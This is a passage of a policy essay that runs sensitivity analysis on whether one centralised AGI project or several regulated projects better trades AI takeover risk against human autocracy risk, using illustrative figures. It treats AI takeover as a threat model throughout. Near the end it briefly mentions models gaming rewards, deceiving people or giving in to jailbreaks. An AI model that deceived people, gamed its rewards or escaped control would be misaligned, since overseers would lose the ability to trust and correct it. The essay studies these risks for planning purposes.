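Hadshar and Davidson conclude that good and bad versions of the same arrangement differ much more than the arrangements differ from each other. A single project could be a monopoly that gives unchecked power to a few people close to the government, or an accountable body with real limits. Regulation of several projects could reliably prevent dangerous outcomes, or waste safety researchers' time without preventing any. The figures below are invented, with r = 0.5.

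| Arrangement | Takeover risk | Autocracy risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects, good regulation | 14% | 10% | 0.183 |
| Several projects, standard example | 20% | 10% | 0.240 |
| Several projects, wasteful regulation | 22% | 10% | 0.259 |
| Single project, limited to training and testing | 12% | 15% | 0.186 |
| Single project, standard example | 10% | 25% | 0.213 |
| Single project, unchecked leaders | 10% | 50% | 0.325 |

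The two standard versions differ by less than 0.03, while the best and worst single projects differ by 0.14. Hadshar and Davidson therefore prefer work that helps under either arrangement, such as better security and ways to keep secret loyalties out of AI systems.

They also expect the quality of the two arrangements to be correlated, because both depend on a competent US government. The arrangements should therefore be compared at similar levels of quality. On these numbers, a government that would handle either one well has little reason to prefer one over the other (0.183 against 0.186), while a government that would handle either one badly would do better to keep several projects (0.259 against 0.325).

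## Sensitivity of the result to each input

In the standard example, the single project's expected loss is lower by 0.0275, in units of the loss from AI takeover. That margin depends on five numbers that nobody has measured: the takeover risk and the autocracy risk under each arrangement, and the badness ratio. A sensitivity analysis varies these numbers to find which changes would reverse the result.

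In *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to judging spending proposals, HM Treasury expects officials to run a sensitivity analysis on their preferred option and calculate its switching values. A switching value is the level an input would have to reach for the option to stop being worthwhile. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes one for an imaginary scheme called Willow, which costs £2 million to set up and produces a net benefit of about £582,000 over five years. The set-up cost could rise to about £2.58 million, an overrun of 29%, before the net benefit fell to zero.

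### One input at a time

The same method gives the points at which the result of the standard example reverses. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their standard values. The last column gives the range of published figures or of values worked out earlier from published positions.

| Input | Standard value | Several projects become better if it is | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
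| Takeover risk, several projects (a₀) | 20% | below 17.1% | 10–50% |
| Takeover risk, single project (a₁) | 10% | above 13.1% | none published |
| Autocracy risk, several projects (c₀) | 10% | below 3.1% | 5–25% |
| Autocracy risk, single project (c₁) | 25% | above 31.1% | none published |
| Badness ratio (r) | 0.5 | above 0.69 | 0.125–1.6 |
| Value after AI takeover (v_A) | 0.2 | above 0.42 | 0.05–0.3 |
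| Value after human autocracy (v_H) | 0.6 | below 0.45 | 0.06–1 |

Only c₀ and v_A have flip points outside their ranges, so an error in either one alone would probably not change the result. The flip points for a₀, r and v_H are well inside their ranges, so changing any one of them to a value that someone with ordinary views might hold can reverse the result.

One percentage point of a₁ changes the margin by 0.00875, while one point of c₁ changes it by 0.0045. A mistake about how safe the project would be therefore shifts the margin about twice as much as an equally large mistake about how autocratic it would be. But people can probably make larger mistakes about c₁, since they have less evidence about it.

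The flip point for a₀ depends on whether a₁ changes with it. The table holds a₁ at 10%, which puts the flip point at 17%, where the project removes 7 points of risk. If the project instead always halved the risk, the flip point would fall to 14.6%. Hadshar and Davidson's figure of less than 10% is below both thresholds, and the median answer at the February 2026 summit, 25%, is above both.

The effect of c₀ can also change direction. A higher c₀ favours the single project if c₁ stays at 25%, but if centralising always multiplies autocracy risk by 2.5, the single project becomes the worse option once c₀ exceeds 13.8%. Calling the result robust to changes in c₀ therefore assumes that a single project would not make a bad political situation worse.

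The margin on a₁ is 3.1 points, about a third of the reduction the project is supposed to deliver. HM Treasury warns that planners systematically underestimate costs and delays and overestimate benefits, and tells them to correct for this at the outset using the forecast errors of similar past schemes. No government has run a scheme much like this one, so the size of the correction is a guess. If a single project delivered a third less safety than its planners expected, it would remove 6.7 points of takeover risk, just short of the 6.9 it needs.

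Switching values also help with harms that nobody can quantify. An analyst can work out how large such a harm would have to be to change the decision, then judge whether it is likely to be that large. Someone might set v_H at 0.6 by considering how comfortably people would live under an autocrat, without counting the loss of political rights. Counting that loss would have to lower v_H by at least 0.15, or 15% of the distance between extinction and the good future, to make several projects better. That does not seem to me a large reduction for permanently losing any say in how the world is run.

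Futures worse than extinction act through r too, and with the probabilities used earlier they push it past 0.69 once T reaches about 16.

### Several inputs together

Changing one input at a time assumes that all the others are exactly right. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes this as the most popular method in the literature and gives a geometric proof that it is inefficient. If each of five inputs can range from its lowest plausible value to its highest, the possible combinations form a five-dimensional cube with the starting estimates at the centre. Changing one input at a time only tests points inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and that ball fills only 16% of it. The rest is mostly corners, where several inputs are wrong at once. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed the practice in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* and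 found that many analyses change only one input at a time.

In the standard example, small errors in several inputs can together reverse the result. If a₀ falls from 20% to 19%, while a₁ rises from 10% to 11%, c₁ from 25% to 27% and r from 0.5 to 0.55, the single project's expected loss rises to 0.242, against 0.235 for several projects. Each change is at most about a third of what would reverse the result on its own, and there is no good basis for preferring the original figures to the new ones.

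The next table varies two inputs, keeping a₀ at 20% and the autocracy risks at 10% and 25%. It shows the single project's advantage, and negative values mean several projects are better.

| Takeover risk with a single project (a₁) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (removes nothing) | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| 10% (removes half) | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.045 |
| 4% (removes four fifths) | +0.12 | +0.08 | 0 |

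For someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, the project must remove four fifths of the takeover risk to break even. At an r of 0.25, removing half is more than enough. The top row gets worse as r rises because a project that removes no takeover risk still adds autocracy risk, and a higher r gives that added risk more weight.

The table below varies four inputs together: a₀ is 10%, 20% or 50%; the single project removes 25%, 50% or 75% of that risk; c₁ is 15%, 25% or 50%; and r is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. With c₀ at 10%, these values make 81 combinations, and the single project is better in 48 of them. Each cell gives the number of combinations in which the single project is better, out of the 27 that share that value.

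| Input | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy risk, single project (c₁) | 25 | 16 | 7 |
| Takeover risk, several projects (a₀) | 9 | 16 | 23 |
| Badness ratio (r) | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| Share of takeover risk removed | 13 | 17 | 18 |

The single project is better in 48 combinations (59%), but the combinations are not equally likely, so 59% is not the probability that it is better. The differences along each row are more informative. Autocracy risk under the single project matters most, followed by how dangerous the situation was to begin with. Much of the argument between supporters and opponents is about the share of takeover risk removed, but this input matters least across these values, partly because the grid leaves out projects that remove no takeover risk or add to it.

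### Inputs that move together

The grid treats the inputs as unrelated, but some of them have common causes. The most important common cause is the difficulty of alignment, which Hubinger pointed out affects both the chance of a takeover and how bad it would be.

Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. In the hard world, takeover risk is 35% with several projects and 15% with a single project, and a takeover loses everything (L_A = 1). In the easy world the risk is 5% under either arrangement, and a takeover loses 0.6. The averages match the standard example, with a takeover risk of 20% or 10% and a loss of 0.8. Multiplying the average reduction by the average loss gives a benefit of 0.10 × 0.8, or 0.08. But the project does all its work in the world where takeovers are worst:

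benefit = ½ × (0.20 × 1.0) + ½ × (0 × 0.6) = 0.10

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.02, which raises the single project's benefit from 0.08 to 0.10. The loss from added autocracy is 0.058 either way, so the project's net advantage is 0.042 instead of 0.022. The covariance can also be negative. If the project removed 20 points only where a takeover would lose 0.6, the benefit would be 0.06 and the net advantage would fall to 0.002.

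One reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought that a takeover would mainly be evidence about which of these worlds we live in. In the hard world, companies kept racing until one built a system able to take over, and its bad values would be unsurprising. If this is right, estimates of v_A should give the hard world extra weight.

The risk of autocracy and the loss from it also share a cause, the quality of the institutions around the project. Suppose a single project is equally likely to be well run, with a 10% autocracy risk and a loss of 0.2 if autocracy happens, or badly run, with a 40% risk and a loss of 0.6. The averages are still the standard 25% and 0.4, but the average of risk times loss is 0.13, not 0.10, because the projects most likely to produce an autocrat also produce the worst ones. With the other figures unchanged, the single project's expected loss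 rises to 0.197 on the original scale, against 0.192 for several projects. This link alone reverses the result, and it seems at least as likely to hold as the one between takeover risk and v_A.

### Why badness ratios should not be averaged

Averaging the possible values of r can give contradictory answers, depending on which outcome is used as the unit. Suppose someone thinks r is equally likely to be ¼ (autocracy is a quarter as bad as takeover) or 4 (autocracy is four times as bad). The average is 2.125, so autocracy seems more than twice as bad as takeover. If they instead measure how bad takeover is in units of autocracy, the possible values are 4 and ¼ and the average is again 2.125, so takeover seems more than twice as bad as autocracy.

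The choice of unit then determines whether a single project can break even. If autocracy is 2.125 times as bad as takeover (r = 2.125), a project that adds 14.5 points of autocracy risk would have to remove 31 points of takeover risk, more than the 20 that exist. If takeover is instead 2.125 times as bad as autocracy (r = 0.47), the project has to remove only 6.8 points.

Ratios cause this trouble because they leave out how much is at stake in each case. A world where autocracy costs 0.04 and takeover 0.01 has the same r as a world where they cost 0.8 and 0.2, though the second matters twenty times as much. The remedy is to average the losses on one scale first, and divide afterwards:

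r = average L_H / average L_A

| | L_A | L_H | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild ruler, worthless AI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Terrible ruler, decent AI | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Average loss, then ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With these losses the two outcomes are equally bad and several projects are better. If the second row had losses of 0.1 and 0.4, its r would still be 4, but the average losses would be 0.45 and 0.3. The correct r would then be 0.67, just low enough for the single project to be better. When one row has an r of ¼ and the other an r of 4, the r calculated from their average losses can be anywhere between ¼ and 4, depending on the losses in each row.

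The geometric mean, √(¼ × 4), is 1 whichever outcome is the unit, but it isn't a reliable shortcut. A reader suggested something similar in the comments on Derek Shiller's *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, which deals with comparisons between species. Shiller replied that it might be a better rule of thumb than the ordinary average, but that no method that starts from the ratios alone can be right. A ratio can rise because one quantity went up or because the other went down, and these call for different decisions. In the example above, the geometric mean would be 1 in both versions, and using it in the second would lead to the wrong arrangement.

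### Uncertainty about morality

Averaging losses works when the uncertainty is about facts, such as whether rulers with secure power become kinder, but it is less clear that it works when the uncertainty is about which moral theory is right.

*Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay by Brian Tomasik on Reducing Suffering, illustrates the difficulty with two buttons, one that spares a human from pain and one that spares two elephants. By an old estimate, elephants have about a quarter as many neurons as people. If someone gives even odds to counting every animal equally and to counting by neurons, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or ½ times as much as helping the human, an average of 1.25. With helping the elephants as the unit, helping the human also averages 1.25, so a person who reasoned this way would keep switching buttons.

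Measuring everything in one unit would settle a factual question about how much elephants feel, but Tomasik argues that nothing settles the moral version. A moral theory ranks options and fixes the relative size of the gaps between them, but multiplying all its numbers by 1,000 doesn't change what it recommends. Someone who averages two theories can therefore make either one dominate by rescaling it. He prefers a parliament model, in which each theory has seats and bargains with the others over how to divide resources among the projects they favour.

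Shiller thinks theories that are not too different can share a unit. People know from their own experience how bad pain is, whatever the right theory of animal minds turns out to be, so he measures other creatures against humans. A commenter objected that an alien could reason in the same way. Suppose a human and an alien each think the other species has a 25% chance of having a tenth as many neurons as their own, a 50% chance of the same number, and a 25% chance of ten times as many. Each then expects the other species to have 3.025 times as many neurons on average, so if only one of their crewmates can be rescued, each will insist on saving the other's crewmate. Shiller replied that the two have different evidence, since each knows only its own experience, and that they need not agree.

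Another commenter imagined someone who had lost all memory of pleasure and pain. This person would pay a penny to switch from helping aliens to helping humans and then, once they had felt something, pay two pennies to switch back. Shiller answered that the person would avoid this loss if they had formed consistent beliefs in advance about how good each kind of experience might be. A critic agreed but had never seen anyone try to state such beliefs, and suspected that they made no sense.

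The scale from extinction to the good future is a shared unit of this kind, and it has the same weakness because it treats the gap between the two as equally important on every moral view. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two views. On the first, only people alive now matter, and the losses are 0.6 from takeover and 0.24 from autocracy, a ratio of 0.4. On the second, the total value of the far future matters, and the losses are 0.7 and 0.84, a ratio of 1.2. Averaging the losses gives 0.65 and 0.54, so r is 0.83 and several projects are better. If a unit of loss on the first view counted for more than about twice as much as a unit on the second, r would fall below 0.69 and the single project would be better.

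Neither theory determines that weight. One way to choose it would be to assume that the death of a person alive today is equally bad on both views. The far-future view also counts all the lives that might follow, so vastly more would be at stake on that view, and r would be close to 1.2. A commenter worried that a theory with extreme numbers could outweigh the others in this way. Shiller accepted the result and suggested that people who dislike it should use another method for deciding under moral uncertainty. Tomasik's parliament is harder to apply here than to charity, because a country must either create a monopoly or not. The factions could still agree to accept a single project only if it had strong checks on its leaders.

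I would keep the averages separate. A person whose two moral views favour the same arrangement does not need an exchange rate between them, and if the views disagree, seeing that is more informative than a blended r.

### Published models of related questions

Two published models include similar tests on related questions, though neither compares one project with several. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much a planner acting for all humanity would pay to lower the risk of extinction from misaligned AI. Assuming a realistic dislike of risk, the planner would pay a great deal even when the risk is small, and would often choose not to build the AI at all if the risk could not reach zero. They could reverse this preference for not building only by letting the benefits of consumption grow without limit, so that abundance might outweigh extinction.

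In Growiec and Prettner's model, changing the shape of the utility function can reverse the answer even when changing the size of a risk does not. The break-even formula also makes an unstated assumption about the shape of utility. If a good future could keep getting better without limit, a comfortable life under someone else's rule would be worth only a tiny fraction of it, so v_A and v_H would both be close to 0 and r close to 1. Growiec and Prettner leave out deliberate misuse by people, so their model does not cover human autocracy.

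Forethought's note on short timelines estimates that the future is worth 30–50% more if advanced AI arrives on a medium timeline than if it arrives soon, mainly because a fast arrival makes extreme power concentration more likely. It also estimates that the future is worth 55–90% more on a medium timeline than on a long one, because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence later.

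These effects are large compared with those in the standard example. Cutting takeover risk from 20% to 10% raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 80% to 90%, a relative increase of 12.5%. A single project therefore stops being worthwhile if futures without takeover are more than 12.5% better with several projects. In the standard example they are 8.6% better. If centralising development concentrated power even half as much as a short timeline does in Forethought's estimate, a single project would not be worthwhile. Forethought compares timelines rather than numbers of developers, so its estimate shows only that the required difference is not far-fetched.

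### Which input is most worth learning about

Sensitivity analysis can also guide research by identifying where new data would reduce uncertainty most. *The future of sensitivity analysis* lists this among the method's main purposes. An input is worth studying if its plausible values fall on both sides of the flip point and being wrong would have serious consequences.

Suppose c₁ is 10% with probability ⅝ and 50% with probability ⅜, which keeps its average at 25%. The single project is better than several projects by 0.095 if c₁ is 10% and worse by 0.085 if it is 50%. A decision-maker who doesn't know which value is correct would choose the single project, for an average gain of 0.0275. Learning the value first would let them choose several projects when c₁ is 50% and avoid that loss. This is worth ⅜ × 0.085, or about 0.032, which exceeds the 0.0275 average gain from choosing the single project.

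| Input | Possible values | Value of knowing it before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy risk, single project (c₁) | 10% or 50% | 0.032 |
| Value after human autocracy (v_H) | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Takeover risk, single project (a₁) | 4% or 20% | 0.023 |
| Takeover risk, several projects (a₀), if a single project halves it | 10% or 50% | 0.018 |
| Autocracy risk, several projects (c₀), if c₁ is fixed | 5% or 25% | 0 |
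| Value after AI takeover (v_A) | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0 |

The probabilities in each row again keep the average at its standard value. Knowing v_A is worth nothing here because the single project wins at both values. Arguments about what misaligned AI would do with the universe therefore have little bearing on this decision, unless they justify a v_A above 0.42.

Research can't tell us much about v_H, because it has no precedent. Autocracy risk under a single project, c₁, is easier to study because it depends on who appoints the leaders, who can inspect the training data and who else gets the models. Lawyers and security specialists can look for weak points in a draft charter. Legislators can also change the charter to reduce the risk, which is more useful than only knowing about the risk. Lowering c₁ from 25% to 15% would raise the single project's margin from 0.0275 to 0.0725.

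The difficulty of alignment, which the table leaves out, may matter more than any input it includes, because it affects several of them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues that assessing this difficulty should be a central priority of any such project. The paper quotes Anthropic's view that alignment could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If developers struggle to stop models from gaming their rewards, deceiving people or giving in to jailbreaks, that would suggest alignment is hard, while fixes that keep working as models grow would suggest it is easy. Developers may not be able to learn by trial and error on the strongest systems, since losing control of one could be permanent.

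In the earlier example with hard and easy worlds, the single project gains 0.141 on the original scale if alignment is hard and loses 0.057 if it is easy. Learning which case holds before choosing would be worth half of 0.057 on that scale, or about 0.036 in the table's units, slightly more than knowing c₁.

Waiting for that evidence would delay the merger, and a late merger would prevent fewer takeovers. Merging at once is worth 0.042 on average. Waiting, and then merging only if alignment proves hard, is better if the late merger still removes at least 13.7 of the 20 points. HM Treasury recommends valuing this kind of flexibility when a scheme is very uncertain or hard to reverse, and a single project is both. The Treasury also warns that the method needs a probability for every scenario and can make guesses look precise.

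### Why a small margin is probably smaller than it looks

Someone who compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimated value will usually be disappointed, because the estimate is high partly because the option is good and partly because of error. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85.

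A similar problem arises in construction, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the choice may still be sensible, and that the mistake is believing the estimate behind it. Results fall furthest short of their estimates when the options are close in value, and Smith and Winkler (2007) still found this pattern after correcting their figures.

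In the standard example, the expected losses from having one project and from having several differ by only 0.0275. Suppose the estimate of each loss has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, which an error of about six percentage points in takeover risk would produce by itself. If the two arrangements were equally good, their estimated losses would still differ by 0.056 on average, about twice the margin in the example.

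The usual correction starts from the value expected before the estimate and moves only part of the way towards the new figure. If true differences between such arrangements centre on zero and are typically about 0.05 in size, the errors above imply a move of a third of the way. The best guess for the single project's advantage then falls to about 0.009, and the chance that it is the better arrangement is about 59%.

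The correction should be larger for arrangements that nobody has tried, and this can change how the options rank. Suppose a strong single project, with a takeover risk of 8% and an autocracy risk of 20%, has an estimated loss of 0.172, while well-regulated companies have 0.183. An analyst might believe three quarters of regulation's estimated improvement over the unregulated loss of 0.24, because governments have regulated dangerous industries before, but only half of the single project's, because it would be a new kind of monopoly. The corrected losses are 0.197 for regulation and 0.206 for the single project, so regulation now ranks first.
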